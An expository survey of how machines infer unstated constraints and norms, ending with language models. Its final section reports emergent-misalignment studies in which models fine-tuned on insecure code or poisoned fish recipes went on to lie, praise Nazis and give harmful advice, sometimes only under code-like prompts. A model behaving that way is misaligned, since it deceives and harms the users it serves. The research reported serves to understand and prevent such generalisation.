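An observer who knows enough about how a machine avoids an obstacle can work out where the obstacle is. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that carry furniture together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. That robot has a safety filter that changes its intended action as little as possible while letting a safety margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction in each step. The margin is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's squared radius.

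Suppose the fraction is one half, the obstacle has a radius of 1 m, and the robot meant to move 3 m forward but moved only 2 m. The shortened step shows that the obstacle is straight ahead. Since the filter intervenes no more than it has to, the margin must have exactly halved. The obstacle's centre must therefore have been 7 m away before the step, so that the margin fell from 7² − 1 = 48 to 5² − 1 = 24.

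A single observation is enough if the filter intervened and the robot can move in every direction that matters. But the observer must know the robot's intended action, its dynamics, the obstacle's shape and size, and the filter's rule. A learner that watches a human driver knows little of this.

### Penalties in place of constraints

Many constraint learners search on three levels, for a cost function, a multiplier and a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth showed in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the multiplier is often unnecessary. The agent maximises r − λc, where r is the reward, c the cost and λ the multiplier, so λ and c affect its behaviour only through their product. In the garden, a cost of 1 for crossing the lawn with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1.

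If the learner can scale its cost function freely, it can drop the multiplier and learn a penalty to subtract from the known reward. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. The equivalence doesn't hold if costs must stay between 0 and 1, as they do in the network that Anwar and colleagues use.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the penalty method on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The basic version broke the hidden rules less often on average than the neural maximum-entropy method. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before its first violation. Most of the improvement came from training the network to keep the penalties on demonstrated behaviour close to zero.

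Hugessen and colleagues show that the three-level search brought no clear benefit on these tasks, where the agent was tested in the same environment it had learned in. They don't conclude that penalties are better in every case, because the results varied a lot between runs and the two methods trained their policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms.

Penalties may also take less data to learn. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can ask about any state and action, and receives the next state and the demonstrator's choice of action. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, these numbers of samples are sufficient:

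- For a penalty: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)
- For a constraint: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor and ε is the allowed error. The second formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 when γ is 0.7, 100 when it is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99.

The constraint learner needs the extra samples to find out which actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's, because it must forbid those actions. The term σ grows when some of these actions are only slightly better, since small differences are harder to detect. Both formulas give guaranteed upper limits, so the difference in practice could be smaller.

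### When the rewards change

A penalty can stop working when the agent moves to a new setting. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an unsafe route has a reward of 2 and a safe route has a reward of 1, but the demonstrator takes the safe route. To explain this, the learner adds −1 − b to the unsafe route's reward, where b is a small positive number. In the new setting, the unsafe route is slightly more rewarding and the safe route slightly less, so this penalty can be too small to keep the agent off the unsafe route.

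| | Unsafe route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 |
| Original reward with the correction | 1 − b | 1 |
| New reward | 2 + b | 1 − b |
| New reward with the same correction | 1 | 1 − b |

The unsafe route now scores b higher than the safe one. A hard constraint would still rule it out, whatever the rewards. A larger penalty would have kept the safe route ahead after this particular change, but the demonstrations don't indicate how large it should be, because every penalty above 1 fits them equally well.

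The agent's goal need not change in the new setting. Yue and colleagues give a second example, a small grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.7. The short route to the goal goes through a forbidden cell. With a penalty of 3 on that cell, the short route is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the detour is better. They then double the reward and make some moves less reliable. The short route is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have had the same effect, because the detour would then have been worth 4.8.

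In general, a penalty fails if the change raises the value of a forbidden action relative to the alternatives by more than the margin the penalty created. In the grid, the margin was 0.5, but the forbidden move gained 4.9 and the detour 1.6, a difference of 3.3.

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost function still blocks actions in a new setting if, in both settings, those actions would break the constraint and earn more than the demonstrator's. The guarantee therefore covers only rules that the demonstrations could reveal. For example, it would keep a robot off the lawn in a new garden where crossing the lawn was again the quickest route. It would not cover the road, even if the road was always forbidden, because taking the road was never quicker in the first garden.

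The experiments used four grid worlds of 7 by 7 cells, each with a start, a goal and some forbidden cells. The demonstrator and both learners began with a reward of 1 at the goal and a 5% chance that any move would be random. The new versions raised the chance of a random move to 10% and the rewards at the four goals to 2, 7, 7 and 15. The penalty learner learned faster in the original grids, but its policies entered forbidden cells in all four new versions. With the learned constraint, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the demonstrator's.

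Multiplying a reward by 7 or 15 is a severe test for a penalty of fixed size. A milder test on the half-cheetah robot raised rewards by 10% and added some noise to the robot's observations. Here too, the penalty learner was the first to stop breaking the rule in the original setting, but it broke the rule again in the new one, and the learned constraint transferred better.

Hugessen and colleagues write that their method loses nothing in transfer, which seems to contradict these results because the two groups use "transfer" differently. Yue and colleagues carry the penalty over at its original size, while Hugessen and colleagues propose to treat the learned function as a constraint in the new task and find a new multiplier for it. In the example with two routes, treating the function as a constraint would rule out any route with a penalty, and the agent would stay safe.

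The experiments are evidence against reusing a penalty at its old size, but a designer could still use the simpler method to learn the constraint. The designer would then have to decide how large a penalty must be for a state to count as forbidden, because a trained network rarely gives permitted states a penalty of exactly zero.

Some learned penalties transfer to new settings. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tested the penalties from their reward decomposition method in new simulated scenarios. The task success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. For some problems, though, no fixed penalty gives the right answer. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints in deep learning, describes a problem where the agent should stop at an intermediate point, exactly at its limit. A small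 penalty makes one extreme the best choice, a large penalty makes the other extreme best, and no penalty makes the intermediate point best.

### Weaker guarantees for soft constraints

A learned soft constraint gives less protection in a new setting because it doesn't ban any action. With a discount factor of 0.7, a cost of 1 counts for only 0.08 after seven steps, so an agent can always enter a state that has a cost and still satisfy the constraint, if it gets there late enough.

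The learned cost function still has one advantage over a penalty, which is that the cost of an action doesn't change when the rewards do. Yue and colleagues tested this in one of their grid worlds with a cost limit of 0.015, raising the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The constraint learner stayed within the limit throughout, while the penalty learner exceeded it only at rewards of 1.6 and above.

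Both can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose a route passes through a square with a true cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.8. We can ignore discounting because it affects all the figures equally. The demonstrator avoids the route, and the learner infers a cost of 0.85, which also explains the avoidance because it is over the limit. In the new setting, there is a 10% chance that the agent slips sideways and misses the square. The route's true expected cost is now 0.9, which is still over the limit. But the learner calculates an expected cost of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is under the limit, so it takes the route.

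Yue and colleagues prove that the learned cost function keeps blocking the actions in question if, in addition, the dynamics stay the same and the policies that were best in the original setting are still best in the new one. These conditions exclude most situations in which a designer would want to transfer a constraint.

### Conditions for good performance

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since an agent could refuse to do anything that the demonstrator didn't do. Yue and colleagues therefore also ask when an agent with a transferred hard constraint will earn nearly as much reward as possible. They assume that the true constraint is the same in both settings, that the agent's policy keeps some randomness, and that every permitted state receives at least a minimum share of visits. The agent's loss is then at most:

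(2/η) × max(d² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/κ)

The distance d measures how far the learned cost function is from the true one, ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour. The angle θ measures how much the dynamics differ, and is zero if they are the same. The term ε₁ is an upper bound on the loss that the learned constraint would cause if the rewards changed but the dynamics didn't. The constants η and κ depend on the problem.

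An error in the learned constraint therefore matters more when the dynamics differ more. If the dynamics stay the same, the first term disappears and only ε₁ is left. If the learned cost function is exact, both terms disappear and the constraint transfers perfectly. Qadri and colleagues' result suggests that the learned cost function won't be exact for machines with momentum, because the learner would recover the inevitable-failure set even from unlimited demonstrations.

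The constants also make the limit very loose. In the experiments' setting, a grid of 49 cells with eight possible moves and a discount factor of 0.7, the constants multiply ε₁ by more than 70 million. A designer can use the formula to identify what to keep similar between the two settings, but not to predict how much reward the agent will lose.

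## What if the people or agents observed sometimes break the rules?

Suppose twenty neighbours use the garden, and all of them normally keep off the lawn. One morning, one of them, late for a train, runs across it. Most people would conclude that the runner broke a rule, especially if another neighbour shouted at them. But a learner that looks for a hard constraint and assumes its demonstrators always follow the rules must conclude that crossing the lawn was always allowed.

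In a group, a constraint is often a norm, a prohibition or obligation that the members share and uphold even though some of them break it. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the study of groups of interacting agents, call working out these norms "norm identification". The simplest evidence is how often people do something. A learner can also watch for sanctions, such as a shout or a fine. If it can guess a person's goal, it can look for cases where the person passes over a plan that would have served that goal just as well or better.

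Frequency alone is weak evidence of a rule, because people also do things regularly out of habit or convenience. The early methods therefore relied on sanctions or detours.

### Mining rules from sanctions

*Internal agent architecture for norm identification* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2009) describes a virtual park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents object to littering and shout or shake their heads at the offender. The learner can recognise these sanctions but doesn't know what provoked them. It looks at the offender's last three actions before each sanction and finds which actions, or sequences of actions, occur most often.

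In all ten sanctions in the paper's example, the offender had eaten and then littered. Littering was the last action in only five, because the other offenders had moved on or started eating again before anyone reacted. The learner therefore ranks a ban on eating and then littering first, ahead of the true rule, a ban on littering. It then asks a nearby agent whether its top candidate is a norm. If the answer is no, the learner asks about each part separately.

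A sanction works like a label from Gold's informant, except that it marks a whole stretch of behaviour as wrong without showing which part. The count also ignores how common each action is overall. In one simulation, some agents punished eating and others punished littering, at the same rate. Eating appeared more often before sanctions because the agents ate twice as often as they littered.

An obligation is harder to find this way, because the sanction is for something the person failed to do. If a waiter shouts at a customer who ate, paid and left, the learner has to compare that visit with visits that ended peacefully and notice that those customers also left a tip.

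In a society where everyone behaves well, there are no sanctions, and this method learns nothing.

### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2013) first assume that everyone complies with the rules. Their learner has the same library of plans as the agents it watches. It infers an agent's goal from the agent's actions (plan recognition), then generates every other plan that would have reached the same goal.

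One of their examples is a ban on passing through London on any journey. Suppose a traveller flies from Aberdeen to Paris through Amsterdam, but could have gone through London or Dublin instead. The learner notes that London and Dublin may be forbidden and Amsterdam may be compulsory. When a second traveller goes through Dublin, the learner rules out a ban on Dublin and an obligation to visit Amsterdam. After many journeys, only the ban on London remains.

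This resembles the earlier reasoning from better trajectories, but the alternatives don't have to be better, so the conclusions are less certain. In the garden, the learner would suspect the road as much as the lawn, since both lead to the door. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that an apparent obligation may be an informal convention or just the most beneficial choice.

The learner also drops a norm for good after a single violation, such as one traveller changing planes in London despite a ban. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest counting the observations for and against each candidate norm, and keeping the norms for which the ratio of the two passes a threshold. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), which they later wrote with Cranefield and colleagues, rejects this extension because it needs too much memory, and replaces the counts with probabilities.

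### Learning from compliance and violation together

The Bayesian learner keeps separate odds for each candidate norm, comparing it with the hypothesis that there are no norms. Odds are convenient because the candidates can overlap. For example, if every route from one place to another passes through either B or C, banning B has the same effect as requiring a visit to C.

The learner assumes that each agent first decides whether to comply. An agent that complies picks at random from the plans that respect the norm, and one that doesn't picks at random from all the plans. If q is the share that comply, then:

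P(plan | norm) = q × P(plan | choice among permitted plans) + (1 − q) × P(plan | choice among all plans)

Suppose the garden's three routes are equally popular without a norm, and 10% of people ignore norms. Under a ban on the lawn, a walker takes the path with probability 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.483, and the road with the same probability. The walker crosses the lawn with probability 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.033. Without a ban, each route has a probability of 0.333. Each observed walk by the path or the road therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 1.45, and each observed walk across the lawn divides them by 10.

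In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues start every norm at odds of 0.5. After ten walks that avoid the lawn, the odds of a ban are about 20 to 1. One person then runs across the lawn, and the odds fall to 2 to 1. About six more walks that avoid the lawn bring the odds back to about 20 to 1.

If the learner assumes perfect compliance, q is 1, and ten walks that avoid the lawn raise the odds of a ban slightly further, to 29 to 1. But crossing the lawn then has a probability of zero under the ban, so a single crossing takes the odds to zero, and no later evidence can raise them.

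Sanctions provide a second factor. In the experiments, 98% of violations drew a sanction, and after any step there was a 1% chance that somebody would punish the agent for reasons of their own. The table shows how each observation changes the odds that the lawn is off limits, both with these settings and with a much lower sanction rate.

| Observation | 98% of violations sanctioned | 5% of violations sanctioned |
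|---|---|---|
| Path or road, no shout | × 1.45 | × 1.45 |
| Lawn, no shout | × 0.002 | × 0.095 |
| Lawn, then a shout | × 9.8 | × 0.60 |

When sanctions are almost certain, a crossing followed by a shout is good evidence for the ban, and a crossing that nobody objects to is strong evidence against it. When sanctions are rare, even a crossing followed by a shout lowers the odds of the ban, because the crossing divides them by 10 and the shout, which might be a private grudge, multiplies them by only 6. A learner that misjudges how often people enforce their norms can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees.

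### How well the Bayesian method works

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on agents travelling through a network of 35 places. The learner considered nearly 2,000 candidate norms, such as "never visit this place" or "after this place, go straight to that one", of which seven were real. It watched some journeys, adopted the norms with the highest odds and then planned its own journeys.

Different norms can permit the same journeys, so the researchers judged the learner by its behaviour. Precision is the share of its journeys that obeyed the true norms, and recall is the share of all permitted journeys that it would make. The table gives both after 20 observations, averaged over 50 runs.

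| Share of agents ignoring the norms | Bayesian: precision / recall | Sanction mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The two older methods inferred so many false norms that they ruled out almost every permitted journey. The comparison may favour the Bayesian method, since the test norms came from the rule language it uses. Its results at 100% are less surprising than they look, because nearly every violation still led to a sanction.

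The Bayesian learner still broke a norm on about a third of its journeys, and more observation didn't help much. When 1% of agents ignored the norms, precision was 63% after one observation and 65% after twenty, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The extra observations mainly taught the learner that journeys it had avoided were allowed.

An earlier summary of the project gave higher figures. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015), a two-page abstract with the same title, reports compliant behaviour at least 70% of the time in societies with many norms and up to 99% in societies with few, both at low rates of violation. In the longer paper, varying the number of norms had no clear effect, so the 99% probably reflects an easy case. Cranefield's talk, *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, repeats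 the range and also describes a second project, which adapted the method to look for norms behind sequences of real political events.

### Richer languages for norms

The Bayesian method needs a complete list of candidate norms, so it can't handle rules of unlimited complexity. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that builds norms out of smaller parts and can generate infinitely many of them. The grammar assigns a 50% probability to there being no norm, and makes short and general norms more probable than long and specific ones.

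The learner samples possible norms using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts with a random norm, replaces a random part of it with a new part, and compares the two versions. The better the new version explains the observations, and the more probable it was before them, the more likely the learner is to switch to it. In the long run, the learner visits each norm in proportion to its probability given the observations.

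In the test, a simulated robot moved five coloured blocks between three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. The learner was given the share of runs in which the robot ignored this norm. When the share was 25% or less, the most probable norm was the true one or an equivalent. At higher rates, the hypothesis that there was no norm sometimes explained the behaviour better.

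The learner also did well when it adopted the norm it had visited most often. Even when 55% of the runs ignored the norm, its precision was 82% and its recall 94%. However, searches from different starting points did not settle on the same distribution, and by a standard measure their disagreement grew as they ran longer, so the visit counts weren't reliable as probabilities.

### Assuming that norms are shared

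The learners above watch a society without affecting it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) studies agents that learn norms from one another and act on what they learn. Each agent assumes that the others all follow the same norms while pursuing their own interests. When someone acts against their own interests, the learner treats this as evidence of a norm, and it can pool such evidence from the whole group. It also assumes that the others know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to estimate what they believe.

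The agents play a game adapted from Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent environments. They earn reward by eating apples, which grow back faster when there are more apples nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Some agents have special roles, such as cleaner. One norm requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty. Another forbids taking apples from another agent's territory.

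The 68 candidate norms form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible combinations. Oldenburg and Tan avoid evaluating every combination by updating the probability of each norm separately, as if it were the only one. For each norm, the learner uses planning to predict what the other agents would do if that norm held. It models them as maximum-entropy agents that incur a penalty for violating the norm but may still do so, so a violation doesn't completely rule the norm out.

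In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of these norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. The exception was a farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. The newcomer's confidence in this norm averaged only 40%. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the obligation didn't exist.

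The newcomer also adopted many norms that nobody held. By the end, it had found 83% of the true norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were true, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. Further observation had made the problem worse. One false norm forbade agents to move when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody ever did so, because the agent that cleaned the river kept it below that level. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Updating each norm separately added to the errors, because the learner could accept several overlapping norms when one would have explained the behaviour.

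The experienced agents never tried to break the norms, so this experiment tests how a learner handles failed attempts to comply, but not deliberate violations.

In a second experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. A ban on picking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each role had only two agents, so a novice had just one other to learn from. Agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, and they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left the others with less evidence that it existed.

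Norms also emerged among three novices who had none at first. When one agent suspected a norm and tried following it, the others took its behaviour as evidence of the norm and became more likely to follow it too. Many of the norms they agreed on had no useful function. Agents that assume norms are shared can therefore turn a coincidence into a norm they do share.

### Habits and widely broken rules

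The frequency of a behaviour is direct evidence of what people do, but not of what they ought to do. Most drivers on a road may exceed the speed limit even though it still applies to them, and everyone in an office may have lunch at noon without being obliged to. Psychologists call a regularity in what people do a descriptive norm, and a rule about what they should do an injunctive or prescriptive norm.

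A learner can sometimes detect a rule that most people break, if it knows how tempting the forbidden act is. Suppose the robot sees 60 lawn crossings in 100 walks. If it expects people to use the three routes equally when there is no rule, 60 is far too many for a ban to be plausible. But the maximum-entropy person with β = 1 crosses an open lawn 84% of the time, so under that model 60 is well below what the robot would expect without a ban. A ban that 30% of people respect would explain the walks about 27 million times better than no ban, but a strong dislike of grass among 30% of the neighbours would explain them just as well.

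To tell a norm from a habit or a taste, the robot can look at how people react when somebody departs from the usual behaviour. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that a convention becomes a norm once people sanction those who depart from it. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013) takes the same view, and gives driving on the left in ancient Rome as an example of a convention. By this test, the person who eats lunch at one o'clock breaks no norm if nobody minds.

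People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 Americans about two scenes, one where a diner left a tray on the table and one where a pedestrian dropped some paper. Seeing the violation made participants less confident that there was a norm against it. When an onlooker then asked the person to return the tray or pick up the paper, participants' confidence rose again.

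A Bayesian model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do predicted the average judgments with a correlation of 0.94. A model with norms but no individual desires had correlations of only 0.38 for the tray and 0.46 for the litter. Many participants were sure that the norms existed before they saw anyone act, so the study is better evidence of how people revise their beliefs about familiar norms than of how they discover new ones.

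But sanctions aren't always visible. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that a speeding fine may arrive days later, too late for an observer to connect it with the offence. A learner by the roadside would see most drivers break the limit and nobody object. Sanctions are also absent when nobody breaks a rule. If every neighbour always keeps to the path, the robot can't tell whether they would object to somebody crossing the lawn.

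People can fill some of these gaps by stating their disapproval. "Please pick that up" identifies the offence, which a shout doesn't, and people can also express disapproval of things nobody has done. Cranefield and colleagues describe earlier work from the EMIL project, in which agents infer norms from commands and value judgments as well as behaviour. They object that a newcomer may not know how to interpret such statements.

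Both kinds of evidence also fail to show who shares the norm. In the main park simulation, 50 of the 100 agents dropped litter and only five punished it, yet the learner concluded that the society had a norm against littering. Savarimuthu and colleagues quote the social theorist Jon Elster, who holds that a norm is social only if other people share it. It isn't clear that the rule against littering meets that condition.

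## Do language models infer unstated rules from examples?

The norm learners could find only rules that their designers had listed or that a grammar could build. A language model, a program trained to predict text, has no such list. Its training text includes much about what people forbid and why, which makes it more likely to propose some rules than others. Given a record of fifty walks round a lawn, it might suggest "keep off the grass" without being given the length of any route. The same training can lead it to the wrong rule when the actual rule is unusual.

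People use language models to infer rules from examples by putting the examples in the model's prompt, training the model on them, or asking it to write down a rule that explains them.

### Examples in the prompt

A model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents built on language models can learn a task's rule this way.

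In one task, the agent must rewrite three customers' notification drafts. One version of the rule requires a lowercase first letter and capitals for the rest, another requires the reverse, and a third requires a capital at the start of every word. The goal and the starting situation are the same each time, so an agent that acts on habit can satisfy at most one version. The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video of a person following it without stating it. There are 110 such tasks on computers and 50 for a simulated two-armed robot.

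The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed under the third version of the rule, first with text and then with video.

| Model | Computer tasks: text / video | Robot tasks: text / video |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 / 81.8 | 26.0 / 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 / 77.3 | 24.0 / 28.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5 / 28.2 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6 / 29.1 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
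| Kimi K3 | 28.2 / 24.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6 / 14.5 | 12.0 / 4.0 |

When three of the models tried a subset of the tasks without the rule, each completed only one to three of the 37 computer tasks and none of the 17 robot tasks. Those few successes were lucky. In Minesweeper, for example, one model opened the first safe cell in reading order, which happened to satisfy a rule about staying close to the top left corner.

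The two strongest models did as well after watching someone follow a rule as after reading it. The other four did better with text on the computer tasks, and much of what they seemed to learn from video was imitation. Liu and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks by comparing how models performed in the exact situation shown in the video and in a new one under the same rule. The four weaker models completed 85% of the tasks in the situation from the video and 46% in the new one. DeepSeek's model completed nine tasks in the first case and two in the second.

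Some videos are also consistent with more possible rules than others. A required text format is visible in the finished document, but if a person draws a box around three cards out of ten, the viewer has to work out what the three have in common, and several answers may fit. Across all six models, text had an advantage of 4.5 points for rules about which items to select and 9.6 points for rules about which procedure to follow, but none for rules about format.

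Before acting, the agents also answered a multiple-choice question about the rule in the video. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the robot questions correctly but completed only 20% of the matching tasks. Most of its failures with the robot were therefore failures of execution, such as a block that didn't settle into its place in a box. Choosing an answer is easier than inferring a rule unaided, though, because the list of answers leaves out almost every rule that might fit.

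The results also depend on which version of the rule the agent gets. With videos, GPT-6 Astra completed 76% of the 37 computer tasks under the third version but only 49% under each of the other two. DeepSeek's model did worst under the third version, at 8%, and best under the first, at 30%. The main table uses only the third version, so it probably exaggerates the gap between these two models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models follow a rule more often when it agrees with what they would expect anyway. In the number puzzle 2048, models did far better with rules to maximise the score or the number of merged tiles, which are common aims in the game, than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. When labelling the difficulty of programming problems, they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd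 or even. The evidence is thin because it consists of these two tasks, reported without figures, and the corner rule may just be harder to carry out.

### Guessing a rule from labelled scenes

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a test in which the agent has to name a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces". The agent sees pictures of blocks, wedges and pyramids, each labelled as following or breaking the rule. It starts with one picture that follows the rule and one that breaks it. It then designs a new scene, predicts the label and is shown the correct one. If its prediction was right, it can guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, it is shown a new scene that the guessed rule would mislabel. The game ends when the agent names the rule or has used up its 30 scenes.

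This is much more help than a watcher of correct behaviour gets, because the agent receives negative examples and can choose what to ask about. The researchers tried three ways of using a language model that can read images:

- The model gets the labelled pictures in a prompt and answers directly.
- The model proposes rules, and a Bayesian program keeps 25 of them, weighted by how well they fit.
- The model names the objects and properties it finds in the pictures, and a search program combines them into rules.

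The table gives the percentage of games won over 28 rules, followed by the percentage of scenes labelled correctly during play.

| Model | Direct answer | Bayesian program | Rule search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 35.7 / 52.5 | 14.3 / 76.0 | 17.9 / 66.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33.6 / 36.2 | 27.1 / 79.6 | 35.7 / 62.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.9 / 45.3 | 16.4 / 78.2 | 10.7 / 59.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.6 / 48.4 | 15.7 / 80.7 | 11.4 / 72.1 |

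Nineteen people played games with six of the rules and won 73%. A program with a vision system trained on these scenes and a built-in language for the rules won 92% of the full set. The four language models are not the strongest available, and the two GPT models ran with low reasoning effort, so stronger models might do much better.

The Bayesian agents labelled most scenes correctly but seldom found the rule, while the people labelled only 54% correctly and usually found it. This can happen because each player labels scenes of its own design. A player can score well by designing scenes with obvious labels, but it learns little from them. The most informative scene is one that half of the remaining rules would permit and half would forbid, so a player who chooses such scenes should expect to mislabel about half of them.

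In a version of the game with written descriptions in place of pictures, randomly generated scenes averaged 0.39 on a scale of informativeness where 1 is a perfect split. The rule-search agent's scenes averaged 0.25, and those from the other two agents stayed below 0.2. With both GPT models, more than a quarter of the Bayesian agent's proposals repeated a scene it had already seen.

The agents also proposed rules that contradicted scenes they had already seen. On average, people's guesses fitted about 90% of the scenes they had seen, while those of the Bayesian and rule-search agents fitted fewer than 80% for most of the game. The direct-answer agent gives the model's rule without testing it. The Bayesian agent tests its rules and picks the best, but all 25 of them can contradict at least one scene.

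Misread pictures account for part of this. The direct-answer agent using GPT-5.6 Terra won 59% of games with written descriptions, up from 34% with pictures. But the Bayesian agent improved with only one of the four models, and no agent built on a language model won at least 60% of its games.

### Examples in training

Developers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, which affects its answers to every later prompt. The examples show what to do in some situations, and the model has to generalize from them to all the others.

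*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case of such inference going wrong, which Betley and others discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

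At least three rules fit the insecure-code examples equally well, because they differ only in situations that the examples don't include:

| Rule | Request for code | Ordinary question | Ordinary question, to be answered in code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | Insecure | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harm the user | Insecure | Harmful | Harmful |
| Harm the user where code is involved | Insecure | Harmless | Harmful |

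The original model behaved partly as the second rule predicts. One possible remedy is to mix in examples of helpful, harmless answers to ordinary questions, which contradict that rule. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when they asked it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

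The helpful examples ruled out the second rule but not the third, because none of them combined an ordinary question with a code format. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't fix this. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, but the models still gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

Another of their experiments used recipes. All the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe, so the examples suggested a narrow rule about fish. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to general questions. It gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time when someone asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip. The model extended the behaviour from fish recipes to conversations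 about the sea, and from poison to other kinds of harm.

### Why the broader rule wins

The examples don't favour a broad rule over a narrow one, so a model's preference for the broad rule has to come from its earlier training or from the way fine-tuning works. An unlucky training run might settle on the broad rule where a different run would find the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for runs that found the narrow rule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well and behaved better on other questions. Such a model may still exist, but the result suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily reach one.

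There is better evidence for the influence of earlier training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses an artificial world in which every task has a good and a bad version. Models saw varying amounts of the bad version in their first stage of training, were then trained to behave well everywhere, and were finally trained briefly on the bad version of one task. When that task was a hard one, the spread of bad behaviour to other areas, relative to the change in the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as early exposure increased.

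Earlier training can also narrow what a model learns from examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), some models went through an extra stage of training before they were given examples of risky advice. On questions outside the area of those examples, they misbehaved at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.41 for similar models given the same examples without the extra stage.

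In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the popular explanation that the examples push the model into a villainous persona, which then acts badly everywhere. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told a model in its prompt to be evil, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were.

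Li and colleagues also rewrote the same content in different formats. Bad medical advice written as conversations produced much more misalignment than the same advice written as code. In one model, the internal change from bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the change from insecure code. The two changes should have been similar if both kinds of data had produced the same general villainous persona.

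These results fit the recipe experiment well, since a question about a fishing trip is closer to fish recipes than a question about a road trip is. But closeness mainly explains where a model will misbehave. It explains less well why insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis at all. Dubiński and colleagues propose that models tend to play different characters in different contexts, and this is compatible with most of the evidence.

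The apparent reason for a behaviour also affects what a model learns from it. In one version of the original experiment, the users asked for insecure code for teaching. The code was still insecure, but the examples no longer suggested that the assistant meant harm. The model trained on them showed no broad misalignment in the original tests.

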